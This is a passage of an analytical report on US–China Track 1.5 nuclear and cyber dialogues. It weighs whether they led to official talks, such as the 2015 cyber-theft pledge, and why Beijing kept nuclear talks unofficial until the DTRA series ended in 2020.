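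In April 2006 President George W. Bush tried again with Hu Jintao, proposing that General Jing Zhiyuan, the commander of the Second Artillery, visit the United States and start talks with the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Roberts calls the result an agreement to begin an official dialogue, but Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA general, describes only an American suggestion. In June 2007 a Pentagon official, Richard Lawless, told Congress that the PLA had not responded. A paper published by the Hoover Institution also found no progress in scheduling Jing's visit.

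An official nuclear dialogue looked more likely in early 2008. After defence officials met in Beijing in February, David Sedney of the Pentagon said the two sides expected to move forward with one "very shortly", according to AFP's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline* (2008). In April the two defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon, a far more modest step than the meeting of commanders that Bush had proposed. Yao attributes the seminar partly to repeated American requests. Both countries also had four years' practice at such seminars through the Beijing dialogue, which may have made this one easier to arrange, though Yao does not say so.

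The two sides agreed to hold a second session. Then the Bush administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan, and in October 2008 the PLA suspended its dialogue with the American military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009). The second session was one of the exchanges cancelled, and the April seminar was never repeated. The PLA suspended contacts again in January 2010 over another sale.

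Meanwhile, the Beijing dialogue continued and grew. For a while, the unofficial talks went on even though official contact had stopped, which is what their supporters say such talks are for. But the Chinese side postponed the Beijing round due in 2018, citing new American sanctions on the PLA's armaments department and its chief.

### The offer of 2010

Roberts is the clearest case of a participant moving into office. He was already a regular at the unofficial talks when he took up his Pentagon post, which he held from 2009 to 2013. During that time, the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review proposed talks with China on strategic stability.

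There is weaker evidence that he brought an idea with him. Americans had raised strategic stability in the first rounds of the Beijing dialogue, but the term came from their decades of dealing with Moscow. The Chinese participants kept asking for an admission of mutual vulnerability, which the offer did not include. At most, the dialogue may have suggested to officials that some Chinese experts were becoming more open to the term "strategic stability".

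By 2013 the administration had been waiting two years for an answer to its invitation. Roberts reports that China's nuclear experts had apparently unanimously advised their leaders to accept, but that the Communist Party rejected the advice. So an idea from the talks, or at least one that both groups of experts supported, reached decision-makers in Beijing.

In 2020, after DTRA had stopped paying for the dialogue, the Trump administration urged China to join its negotiations with Russia on New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Li Bin, the Chinese arms control scholar, pointed out that the treaty's counting rules could not apply to China's force and that Washington had not explained what would replace them. When reporters asked about this in August 2020, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said he could not discuss the details. Li thought American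 and Chinese experts should have discussed the matter before Washington invited China to join.

The suggestion was good because experts can work on technical problems like counting rules with little political risk. It probably would not have changed the outcome, because China objected to joining at all.

### A glossary and a training centre

The glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2015 is the government action most likely to have started in unofficial talks. China led the work, and Chinese participants said the scientists' 2008 glossary had made their government willing to lead it.

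Other explanations are possible. The five governments had begun regular consultations, known as the P5 process, and wanted something to present at the 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A glossary also allowed China to lead a nuclear project without disclosing how many warheads it had. The unofficial glossary probably did affect China's choice of project, but it did not commit any government to changing its forces. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) argues that the P5 process has produced no tangible results on arms control.

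On nuclear security, the two governments were ahead of the experts in the unofficial dialogues. In 2011, when President Obama was pressing the subject on governments around the world, they agreed to build a centre to train people to protect nuclear materials from theft and sabotage. It opened on the outskirts of Beijing in March 2016. Nuclear security also came up in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, but Roberts recalls that it did not stay on the agenda, because so much high-level official work was under way that the topic had become sensitive.

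Li claims more broadly that official and unofficial expert exchanges significantly helped prepare two agreements on which the United States and China cooperated, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. The claim is plausible for the test ban, because verifying it raised difficult scientific questions and the two countries' scientists had been meeting since 1988. But Li does not separate the effect of the unofficial meetings from that of the official ones, and both agreements involved several other governments.

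### Official nuclear talks from 2023 to late 2026

Senior American and Chinese officials next met to discuss nuclear risks in Washington in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi were about to meet in California, which is enough to explain the timing. The unofficial talks probably did not prompt the meeting, since the DTRA series had ended and the Shanghai meeting that revived the contacts did not take place until March 2024. China declined a second official round and in July 2024 announced it had suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. It had given the same reason for losing interest in the Pentagon seminar sixteen years earlier.

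New START expired on 5 February 2026, which gave Washington a new reason to seek talks. Later that month an unnamed State Department official said American and Chinese officials had held a "preparatory" meeting in Washington and would meet again in Geneva on 24 February (AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026)). The official described the Geneva meetings as "a little bit more substantive". China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said publicly that it was unrealistic to expect China to join three-way talks.

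The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still dates the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control to November 2023. But it mentions quiet meetings in 2026 on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, so the two accounts differ mainly over what counts as an arms control meeting. The State Department official also had reason to make the contacts sound like progress.

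Some of those meetings dealt with an American accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020. The international monitoring network had recorded two seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on 22 June, but they were far too weak for it to establish what had caused them.

In October 2026 CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) attributes the story to a single source. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that senior Chinese officials, speaking to its magazine Arms Control Today, denied having proposed any visits. Such visits would partly restore the laboratory exchanges that Washington ended in 1998, and would follow up on the 2013 Beijing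 meeting, where Chinese weapons scientists wanted to do more work on verification. If China did propose them, that would be a striking example of transfer. The five nuclear powers also consulted in New York that month, but none of them has described the result.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The promise is one sentence in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders gave no time frame and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

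A week earlier, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had announced that former American officials and its own experts had been in Beijing for its talks on fail-safe measures (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026)). Nuclear weapons were apparently on the summit agenda because Trump insisted, and he had been asking for three-way talks since his first term, so the timing is weak evidence that the experts' work led to the presidents' promise. The fail-safe workshops could still matter, because the new dialogue has no published agenda and accident prevention would be one of the easier topics to include.

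Xi's statement at the summit left out China's usual condition, that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, suggesting that China still holds to this condition in some form. As of early December 2026, the three countries have promised a dialogue but set no date for it, and the United States and China still have no regular official nuclear talks with each other.

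### The cyber working group and the indictments

Official cyber talks followed much more quickly. The CSIS–CICIR dialogue was less than four years old when an official US–China cyber working group met in Washington on 8 July 2013. In UPI's *U.S., China discuss cybersecurity*, a State Department spokeswoman said the group would share views on international law and norms, raise concerns and develop ways of cooperating. CSIS and CICIR had set out similar aims in their joint text a year earlier. Several of the government departments involved had also sent people to the institutes' meetings.

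The unofficial dialogue therefore probably helped both governments prepare an agenda, but it is harder to argue that it caused them to meet. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced a large hacking campaign to a PLA unit in Shanghai, and in May the Pentagon accused China of using cyber-espionage against American interests. China called the charge baseless. The US government wanted an official setting to press the complaint, and would have wanted one regardless of what the institutes did.

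The working group lasted less than a year. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with breaking into American companies in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries, and into a trade union's network, to steal information that would help Chinese competitors. A trial was unlikely because China was not going to hand over its officers. The charges added names and photographs to an accusation that American officials had previously made in general terms. They covered only theft for commercial benefit, the kind of spying the Americans wanted to outlaw.

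China responded by suspending its participation in the working group. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) says that the two governments did not officially discuss cybersecurity again until December 2015, apart from some quiet contact. That account understates the role of the quiet contact, which produced the period's most important agreement.

### The pledge of September 2015

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information for commercial advantage. Gady (2016), in *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace*, quotes a later official text that repeats the commitment. The pledge applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

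This wording left governments free to spy for national security and to deny that they had "knowingly" supported a particular group of hackers. Even so, China had accepted in writing the distinction between commercial and security espionage, as the United States had been asking it to do for years.

The Americans in the CSIS–CICIR dialogue did argue for this distinction first. But as late as February 2015 RAND saw little movement on either side, and seven months later Xi agreed to what the Chinese experts had refused to debate. If the talks had persuaded China, there would probably have been some sign of it during them.

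The main Chinese negotiator had not taken part in the dialogue either. Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Party commission that oversees the police and the intelligence services, travelled to Washington earlier that September to prepare the agreement. *China, US hold talks to bridge cybersecurity differences* (Shih, 2016) describes him as China's de facto security chief. His commission oversaw CICIR's parent ministry, so he may have seen reports on what Americans had told CICIR's researchers. Nobody outside China knows whether he did, or whether the reports made any difference.

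American pressure is a better explanation, although not all of it worked in the same way. The indictments came sixteen months before the pledge and immediately ended the official talks, so on their own they look more like an obstacle to agreement than a cause of it. But they showed that the United States was willing to accuse serving officers by name, which probably made China take the next threat more seriously.

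That threat was sanctions. In April 2015 Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which let the government impose economic sanctions and travel restrictions on the people behind them. Shortly before Xi's visit, news outlets reported that the administration was considering using these powers against China. The timing of the pledge fits this threat far better than it fits the indictments or the unofficial talks. The government could also have sanctioned companies that benefited from stolen secrets, which would have made the theft less worthwhile.

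The summit added a deadline, because it would have humiliated Xi if the United States had punished Chinese companies just before or after his visit to Washington. Obama also needed a result to show for hosting him. A narrow promise suited both leaders, and China could present it as consistent with its long-standing claim that it did not sponsor hacking.

Xi was also preparing a complete reorganisation of the PLA, and may have been glad of an excuse to bring its hackers under tighter control. If so, China gave up less by making the pledge than it appeared to.

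The unofficial talks played a supporting part at most. After several years of meetings, Chinese specialists knew that the Americans were not demanding an end to all espionage, which would have sounded absurd after Edward Snowden's disclosures. This may have made the pledge quicker to draft. But American officials had also explained in public which kinds of espionage they objected to, and the indictments gave examples. Even Segal, who took part in the dialogue, does not claim any credit for it when he discusses the pledge in his November 2017 note. The threat of sanctions just before a summit is the most convincing explanation for the pledge, which might well have looked the same if the institutes had never met.

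### Did the hacking fall?

Commercial hacking from China probably did fall, but the decline began before the pledge. In June 2016 FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant, reported that the activity it observed from Chinese hacking groups had dropped significantly since 2013. The Strategist's *Cyber wrap* (2016) lists FireEye's explanations: Mandiant's exposure of the PLA unit, the American legal action and the reports of possible sanctions. FireEye had an obvious interest in the first explanation, but the timing supports it. Neither the September 2015 pledge nor the PLA's reorganisation, which got under way only around the end of that year, can explain a decline that began in 2013.

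A company like FireEye can count only the intrusions it detects. Gady reported that Chinese hackers had become more careful about covering their tracks, which would reduce the count even if they were stealing as much as before. FireEye described the remaining operations as "more focused, calculated, and still successful in compromising corporate networks".

Other observers in 2016 were divided. A former US National Security Council official told the *Financial Times* that the days of "smash-and-grab" hacking from China seemed to be over. Gady thought the pledge and the threat of sanctions had together had some effect, but conceded that the reduction was hard to verify independently. According to Shih, American officials had not conclusively determined that the pledge had reduced attacks on US companies. Their caution deserves some weight because they had access to secret intelligence and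 a political interest in announcing a success.

The improvement lasted about two years. Segal wrote in November 2017 that security companies had reported a significant decrease in commercial hacking until the previous month, although China might have moved some of its effort to South-East Asia and to traditional espionage. Chinese hackers now seemed to be targeting technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the pledge might not cover. At that month's round of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue, the American side expressed concern about "backsliding" and asked China to respect the spirit of the agreement as well as the letter, but Segal heard no reply.

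In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies around the world by breaking into the firms that managed their networks. American officials said the men had worked with a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security and that the theft broke the 2015 pledge. CICIR belongs to the same ministry, so if the charges were accurate, the ministry was stealing commercial secrets in the same years that CICIR was hosting Americans to talk about restraint.

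### The hotline and the shared email channel

The two governments also set up regular contacts to carry out what the presidents had agreed. They held the first ministerial dialogue on cybercrime in December 2015 and the second in Beijing in June 2016. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security withdrew from the Beijing meeting after the mass shooting in Orlando, so Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary, led the American side opposite China's minister of public security. The two sides agreed on procedures for a hotline, which they planned to test before September, and on a second joint tabletop exercise, following one in April. A separate group of senior experts on international norms first met in May, and the State Department called the discussion "fruitful".

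The ministers also promised to cooperate against phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a network. The Diplomat found this striking because most of the state-sponsored attacks that investigators had confidently traced to China had begun with phishing.

Practical progress was slow. In June 2016, Spaulding told reporters that she was "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" and was working on permanent ones. Some observers mocked the announcement, but the resulting email link had handled more than 2,000 incidents by January 2017, by the Chinese side's count. Segal, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, presented the link as a concrete sign that both the official dialogue and the unofficial talks he had attended were valuable.

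Segal's claim is better supported than most. In 2012 the two institutes concluded that their countries lacked an adequate channel for a cyber emergency. The US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security, which later ran the official dialogue, had both sent representatives to the institutes' meeting in 2011. The institutes also tried out crisis scenarios five years before the governments held an exercise. It isn't known whether any of the same people worked on the channel, and the two governments, which were accusing each other of hacking, probably didn't need experts to tell them they should have one. Still, both the idea and the organisations were present in the earlier unofficial talks, which is a stronger link than the evidence shows for the pledge.

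The channel handled everyday cybercrime, not the emergencies the institutes had worried about. Like the other arrangements, it depended heavily on the two presidents. In June 2016 Meng told Spaulding that he hoped to use the remaining six months to leave "more of a political legacy for President Obama". At the unofficial round the following January, Chinese participants asked Segal several times whether Donald Trump would continue the official talks. He did at first, and in April 2017 he and Xi created a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, one of four new official channels. It met that October. Relations then deteriorated quickly, and Yao writes that almost all dialogues between the two governments halted. It is unclear what happened to the email link.

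### Why cyber talks became official and nuclear talks barely did

The cyber talks became official within four years and produced a presidential pledge within six. The only official counterpart to fifteen years of the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear dialogues was one Pentagon seminar, even though the nuclear experts had met more often and over more years, with more support from the Pentagon. This suggests that unofficial discussion was not the main reason governments began official talks, since official nuclear talks would then have been expected to start first and last longer.

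US pressure explains much of the difference between the cyber and nuclear cases. In the cyber case, Washington could threaten sanctions that would hurt Chinese companies, and China could make the promise it wanted without revealing anything about its armed forces. But the same kind of pressure had wrecked the working group in 2014, and the agreements that followed did not survive the wider quarrel after 2017. In the nuclear case, the Americans mainly wanted China to talk about its weapons, and had little to threaten it with if it refused. In one attempt at pressure, they ended the unofficial dialogue in 2019. They lost their best source of Chinese views, and China did not agree to official talks for another four years.

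## Why China kept nuclear talks unofficial

Chinese participants gave the Americans at least six reasons for refusing official nuclear talks. Most of the reasons make sense on their own, but some contradict each other, and others are hard to reconcile with China's willingness to talk officially about cyber security and nuclear materials. Santoro and Gromoll trace the refusal to people "at very senior levels", so the Chinese experts in the dialogues were defending a decision others had made, and many of them disagreed with it.

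### The difference in numbers

Chinese participants said it made no sense to discuss strategic stability officially while the American arsenal was so much larger. In *Talk, Talk, Talk*, Zhu Junwei (2024), who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, still gives this gap as China's reason for rejecting the openness Washington wants. Zhu cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates of 5,044 American warheads and 500 Chinese ones. Beijing disputes the Chinese figure.

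This is a good argument against joining negotiations on cuts, but a poor one against talking at all. The Americans mostly wanted to discuss doctrine and how a crisis might escalate, which doesn't require equal numbers, and Chinese experts discussed both with them for fifteen years. Those experts also held that two unequal forces could be stable as long as the smaller one could always retaliate. If they are right, inequality hardly makes such discussions pointless.

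If the gap between the arsenals had been the real obstacle, China should have become more willing to hold official talks as its own arsenal grew, and there is only slight evidence that it did. China refused throughout the years of the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, then sent officials to Washington in November 2023, when it had about 500 warheads. But it suspended those talks eight months later over Taiwan, while its arsenal was still growing. In February 2026, with about 600 warheads, China was using the old argument again. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear strength was "not at the same level" as that of the United States and Russia, and that asking it to join disarmament talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" (RT 2026, in Spanish). That October she told reporters that the United States should first meet its special responsibility to disarm, according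 to the Chinese state broadcaster CRI's *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야* (2026).

Neither statement gives a ratio at which talks would become fair, and the ratio depends on whether stored warheads count. A column in The Cipher Brief put the American arsenal at 1,550 deployed warheads and another 2,000 in storage. If China reaches the projected 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have almost two-thirds as many as the United States had deployed, but less than a third of the American total, so Beijing can keep citing the gap in total warheads for a long time.

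### Secrecy and the army

The Chinese also expected official talks to bring demands for transparency, and they told the Americans that secrecy is part of how a small force deters. Their reasoning is sound, because an attacker who has located 100 missiles but thinks the country might have 150 can't be sure of destroying them all.

Official talks would have made it harder for China to stay vague. A general attending in a private capacity can offer an opinion without committing the government, but at an official meeting the Americans would record the same remark as China's position.

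*Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (Li 2011), by a former weapons scientist, is the best-known Chinese rebuttal of this explanation. It compares the Second Artillery, which operated China's land-based missiles, with the laboratories that design its warheads. Li Bin argued that secrecy and foreign pressure to talk could not explain why the missile officers were reluctant to attend meetings, because the scientists faced both and went readily. Li attributed the difference to expertise, since the scientists had been going to international meetings since the late 1980s, starting with technical subjects on which they could argue with graphs and formulas, and the officers had no such experience.

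The scientists used the Chinese word *weishe* to mean deterrence, while the PLA used it to mean coercion. Li says the Second Artillery had not fully accepted the glossary that American and Chinese scientists published in 2008. This partly answers Wheeler's question about the glossary's standing inside China. Li wanted American universities to invite young missile officers, and the Pentagon to write a second glossary with the PLA.

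The comparison assumes that the two institutions had the same kind of secret to protect. A physicist can explain how to verify a warhead's dismantlement without revealing where any missile is, whereas a missile officer knows what an attacker would want to know. Li's explanation has also become less convincing over time, because inexperience can more easily explain a delay of several years than one of twenty. In 2011 Li expected that growing expertise would lay the ground for high-level military talks "in the near future". Roberts found that expertise had grown by 2020, but there were still no such talks. Zhu was still citing inexperience in 2024, partly because reforms and personnel changes in the PLA had put newcomers in charge of the subject.

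Li was right that the army did not simply avoid Americans. According to Li, the officers it sent to the unofficial meetings included professors from the Second Artillery's colleges. One participant from the force had called excessive secrecy a sign of "a lack of self-confidence" in a 2007 article. At a round in 2011, a major general from the Second Artillery was "very interactive throughout", according to the organisers' report (Pacific Forum, 2019).

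The PLA seems to have tolerated conversation but resisted any standing obligation to disclose information, rather than vetoing all contact, as the common American theory holds. In July 2026 China test-fired a missile with a dummy warhead from a submarine. The US State Department asked China to commit to regular notification of all its intercontinental missile and space launches, as the other four recognised nuclear powers do (Sputnik's *美國呼籲中國軍備談判* (2026)). Such notices don't reveal how many missiles a country has or where it hides them. If China still won't commit to them, it is more secretive than it needs to be to protect a small force.

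### The Soviet example, and what the talks would be about

Chinese participants said they did not want nuclear weapons to become the "centerpiece" of relations with Washington, as they had been for Moscow. They also expected official talks to turn adversarial once the Americans began pressing for numbers. China once acted on the first concern, which suggests it was sincere. In military talks in 2017, by Zhu's account, PLA officials proposed an official dialogue on strategic stability that would also cover politics, the economy, science and technology. The United States declined because it wanted to keep to nuclear matters. Nuclear weapons became more important in the relationship anyway, as Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA general, acknowledges.

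The American reviews of the dialogues don't discuss this offer at length, and Zhu gives few details. The Americans had reason to be wary, since a meeting with such a broad agenda could easily run out of time before it got to missiles. Still, the offer complicates the usual account, in which Beijing kept refusing Washington's requests, because by 2017 each side had turned down the other's version of the same dialogue.

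The quarrel over definitions was really about this agenda. Chinese participants explained that when President Obama invited China to talks, they did not fully grasp what he wanted to discuss, and some later blamed the refusal on his administration's failure to define strategic stability. The complaint was fair. Santoro concedes that American official documents use the term without ever defining it. Zhu quotes an American official, Edward Warner, who in 2011 distinguished three senses:

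- no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them;
- no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the world.

Washington wanted to talk about the narrowest of these, and the PLA's proposal was closer to the broadest.

Zhu proposes that unofficial experts agree on a definition before officials meet. But the experts had been working on the term since 2004. They could explain the two meanings to each other, but could not decide for their governments what an official meeting would cover. Officials normally settle such questions in preparatory talks, which China could have requested.

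American policy was also inconsistent. In the 2020 volume edited by Roberts, Li recalled that American experts used to prefer China outside treaties like New START, because joining would raise its nuclear status, but then suddenly wanted it in without anyone explaining why. Santoro and Gromoll noted that Chinese participants had resisted the American idea of strategic stability under Obama, but began to argue in terms close to it after the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review, just as Washington stopped using the phrase. Beijing has since adopted its own version of the phrase, as in the China Daily headline *China willing to enrich constructive strategic stability with US* (2026).

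The demand that Washington accept mutual vulnerability was harder to meet. Liu Chong of CICIR explained the reason for it in the article translated by Sinification. If the United States can't tolerate a China that is able to retaliate, Chinese scholars suspect that it wants to keep the option of threatening China in a crisis. An official meeting would have been the obvious place to press this serious worry, but Beijing would not join official talks until Washington made the main concession that those talks might have produced.

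### "When the conditions are ripe"

The standard Chinese answer was that official talks would begin "when the conditions are ripe", and that Americans had to be patient and show "mutual respect and trust". Lewis Dunn, the former arms control official, complained that it "never became clear" to the Americans why the time was not ripe or when it would be.

Recent answers are only a little more specific. At a roundtable in Tokyo in January 2026, Santoro described his current dialogue. The summary, JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), records a Chinese demand that the two countries address structural problems in their relationship before discussing arms control. In October the Chinese embassy in Washington told journalists that consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests (Sputnik,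 *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件*, 2026).

Mistrust alone does not explain China's refusal to hold official nuclear talks. The two governments opened official cyber talks in 2013, while the United States was publicly accusing the PLA of theft, and resumed them in 2015, after the United States had indicted PLA officers. Yao recalls that before the end of 2017 the two countries had exchanges, many of them official, on almost every issue between them. They even cooperated officially on nuclear security, for example on the training centre near Beijing. Chinese participants told Santoro and Gromoll that China needed American expertise to control its exports and protect its nuclear materials.

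In these cases China had something to gain or to avoid. It wanted American know-how for its nuclear materials, and in 2015 it wanted to escape sanctions. Official talks on nuclear strategy offered much less. China could already read American policy in published documents, and former American commanders flew to Beijing to explain it, largely at the Pentagon's expense. Official talks would also have brought demands for numbers. Roberts reports a harsher American view, that China's leaders would rather nurse a grudge and benefit politically from criticising American nuclear policy than solve the problem. One can doubt that view and still conclude that they saw little reason to agree to official talks.

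Suspending talks also puts pressure on a side that badly wants them. China broke off official nuclear contacts after arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and again in 2024. Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI, who introduced Liu's article for Sinification, writes that most of the interruptions came from what China sees as American disregard for its fundamental interests, Taiwan above all. Beijing could see from every American request how much a suspension would hurt. But this explains the interruptions better than the years in between. China did not answer Obama's invitation for at least two years, though it was talking to Washington about most other things during that time.

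Beijing may also have avoided official talks because it didn't know what it would say. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* argues that China's nuclear policy has become increasingly incoherent, and that outsiders would do better to encourage debate inside China than to pursue agreements it is unlikely to sign. A government that hasn't decided how large a force it wants would find official questions awkward. This may well help explain China's reluctance after about 2016, when Xi began promising greater strategic capabilities. It is less convincing for the earlier years, because China's leaders had reviewed and reaffirmed the policy by 2008.

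The most persuasive of these explanations are that China had nothing to gain from official nuclear talks and that it feared having to disclose more. Only the lack of gain fits both its refusal of those talks and its participation in talks on cyber and nuclear security.

### Unofficial talks as a substitute

After the Americans had asked many times for official talks, Chinese participants began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful unofficial dialogue. This alarmed the Americans. They had built the dialogue partly to prepare for official talks, and it might instead be giving China a reason to avoid them.

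The United States had already tried to push China into an official meeting in 2010. It invited China to comment on that year's Nuclear Posture Review while the review was still being drafted, but China declined. When the review was finished, American officials offered China a detailed briefing on the public version, but only through an official channel. China declined that too, "no doubt with confidence that it could get the information it wanted elsewhere", as Santoro and Gromoll put it.

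China was right to be confident. The Beijing dialogue regularly included briefings on the US Nuclear Posture Reviews, and by 2011 American participants were reporting that their Chinese counterparts still viewed the 2010 review favourably. US pressure for official talks had little chance of working while the US government was also funding the unofficial ones.

After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, the organisers of the dialogue were ready to draft an agenda for official talks, but Beijing was not interested. American officials began to warn more bluntly that they would not accept the unofficial dialogue as a permanent replacement and might stop funding or attending it. Cossa and colleagues put "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue" in the title of their report on the Beijing round of February 2015. A year later an American participant said that patience was "giving way to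 skepticism" that China would ever agree to official talks.

Li had already rejected this idea in 2011, when he called it "wrong-headed" to blame the unofficial talks for the Second Artillery's reluctance, since its officers learned from them how such discussions worked. The dates support him on the main point, because China had failed to follow up on a summit promise of nuclear talks in 1997, seven years before the Beijing dialogue existed. But the dialogue probably made refusing easier, because China could turn down official talks and still hear what officials thought.

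At the 2020 workshop that Roberts organised, the Chinese participants responded to the complaint by blaming the American wish for official talks, which they called unrealistic. They had a point about the unofficial channel's value, which the Americans did not dispute. But the Americans had openly treated official talks as the goal for years, and they worried that China would be content to keep the talks unofficial indefinitely.

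### How the dialogues ended

About 80 people attended the last Beijing round on 17 and 18 August 2017 (Pacific Forum (2018)). In late summer 2018, the Chinese hosts said they were not ready to hold the next one that autumn. The 2019 Hawaii round went ahead, but the Chinese side then did not commit to hosting that year either. After consulting other agencies, DTRA gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule. No meeting followed, and DTRA formally ended the series that month. By then, the Covid-19 pandemic would have made a large gathering in Beijing close to impossible anyway.

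Yao records four reasons that the Americans gave the Chinese side:

- The Chinese organiser had not responded adequately to repeated calls for a new Beijing round.
- China's secrecy and its growing arsenal called for something more formal than Track 1.5.
- The dialogues had failed to bring about official talks.
- Fewer senior Chinese were attending, which made the meetings less valuable.

Roberts describes a more mixed decision, in which several agencies were frustrated with the dialogue but disagreed about what to do. The meetings were producing fewer new insights, DTRA wanted the money for dialogues among American allies and partners, and some officials felt that the United States had to carry out its threat or stop making it. The Cipher Brief column attributes the decision partly to China's refusal to join three-way arms control talks with the United States and Russia. Roberts places the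 American push for those talks after DTRA had withdrawn, so the column seems to have combined two separate American complaints.

The Chinese explanation puts more weight on how the United States treated the participants. Yao says visas became harder to get, officials harassed several Chinese participants at American airports, and those who got in faced new security restrictions. People began to worry about their personal safety. Li adds that Washington had imposed sanctions on organisations that traditionally took part. More generally, the Chinese side blamed the Trump administration's combative approach.

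Both sides agree that Chinese attendance fell. Problems with visas and at airports are a good explanation for the smaller delegations in Hawaii, and Santoro and Gromoll thought immigration trouble a more likely reason than protest for the Rocket Force's absence in 2019. But travel problems can't explain why China failed to host in Beijing, where its own experts needed no visas. China cited sanctions as the reason for the 2018 postponement, which is believable. It also meant that China was now treating the unofficial talks much like official ones, as something to withhold when Washington gave offence. Roberts mentions that the Chinese organisers were finding it harder to get approval for meetings in Beijing, which suggests that the obstacle was at a higher level.

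The American explanation is also incomplete. China's growing and secretive arsenal is a reason to want better contact with the people who know about it, but it justifies closing the existing channel only if doing so was likely to open a better one.

### What the Americans got for it

Ending the series saved DTRA about $330,000 a year on average and showed that the threat had been serious. But the United States could carry out the threat only once, and the Americans, who had few other ways of hearing from the PLA, lost at least as much as the Chinese.

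At the workshop in September 2020, six months after the formal end, senior Chinese participants said that Beijing had become more open to talks with Washington, and "on any topic". One said that the government had asked think tanks to recommend subjects. These statements are the best evidence that the closure worked, but the same participants also described continuing opposition. The workshop also took place six weeks before an American presidential election, when Beijing had good reason to prepare for a new administration. No official nuclear meeting followed until November 2023, and that one coincided with a summit.

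Santoro notes that funding for such talks had largely dried up and that only a few online exchanges took place during the pandemic, when evidence of China's nuclear build-up came out. The Americans therefore had fewer chances to ask about the new missile silos, though Chinese experts might have had no good answer.

When unofficial meetings resumed in Shanghai in March 2024, China had not accepted the American condition. The American argument did not persuade Zhu, who admitted at the end of 2024 that unofficial talks were not enough but recommended holding more of them before any official ones. Despite some quiet official contact in 2026, China still firmly refuses any discussion that might limit its build-up, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026).

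## Why findings seldom reached policy, and how US–Soviet talks differed

Most ideas from the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues lapsed without either government formally rejecting them. One proposal on missile defence is documented well enough to show how this happened. Hu Side, the former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, raised an early version in Beijing in November 2010. Wheeler reports that the retired ambassador Linton Brooks turned it into a plan in Honolulu the following June. Under the plan, government technical experts from both countries, including staff of the US Missile Defense Agency, would spend several days working out together what American interceptors could do against Chinese missiles. A separate joint study would assess the North Korean missile threat. The United States and Russia had recently completed a similar study.

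The proposal had a senior backer on each side and addressed the complaint that Chinese participants raised most often. Engineers could also have answered much of the question. Yet in 2020 Lewis Dunn, writing in the volume edited by Roberts, still regretted that no joint analysis had taken place.

Experts attending in a private capacity could not have done the study by themselves. The Missile Defense Agency would have had to discuss how well its interceptors performed, and Chinese weapons scientists would have had to describe the missiles those interceptors might face. Both groups needed their governments' permission. Washington and Moscow had official channels for arranging such a study, but China was declining American invitations to open a channel with the United States.

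Brooks also proposed that the United States notify China before launching a new type of long-range non-nuclear missile, to reduce the risk of China mistaking one for a nuclear attack. He took the idea from Elaine Bunn and Vincent Manzo, two American defence researchers. In 2013 Bunn took over Roberts's old post at the Pentagon, where she was well placed to promote it. Her appointment evidently wasn't enough, because thirteen years later the State Department was still asking China to commit to regular launch notices of its own.

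### Where advice stopped in Beijing

The Chinese experts' advice on official talks got further. After the Sunnylands summit of 2013, many Chinese participants told Santoro, Gromoll and their colleagues that they would recommend accepting the American offer. Roberts later learned that the expert community had "apparently" been unanimous and that the Party had rejected its advice. He does not say which body considered the advice or what reasons it gave.

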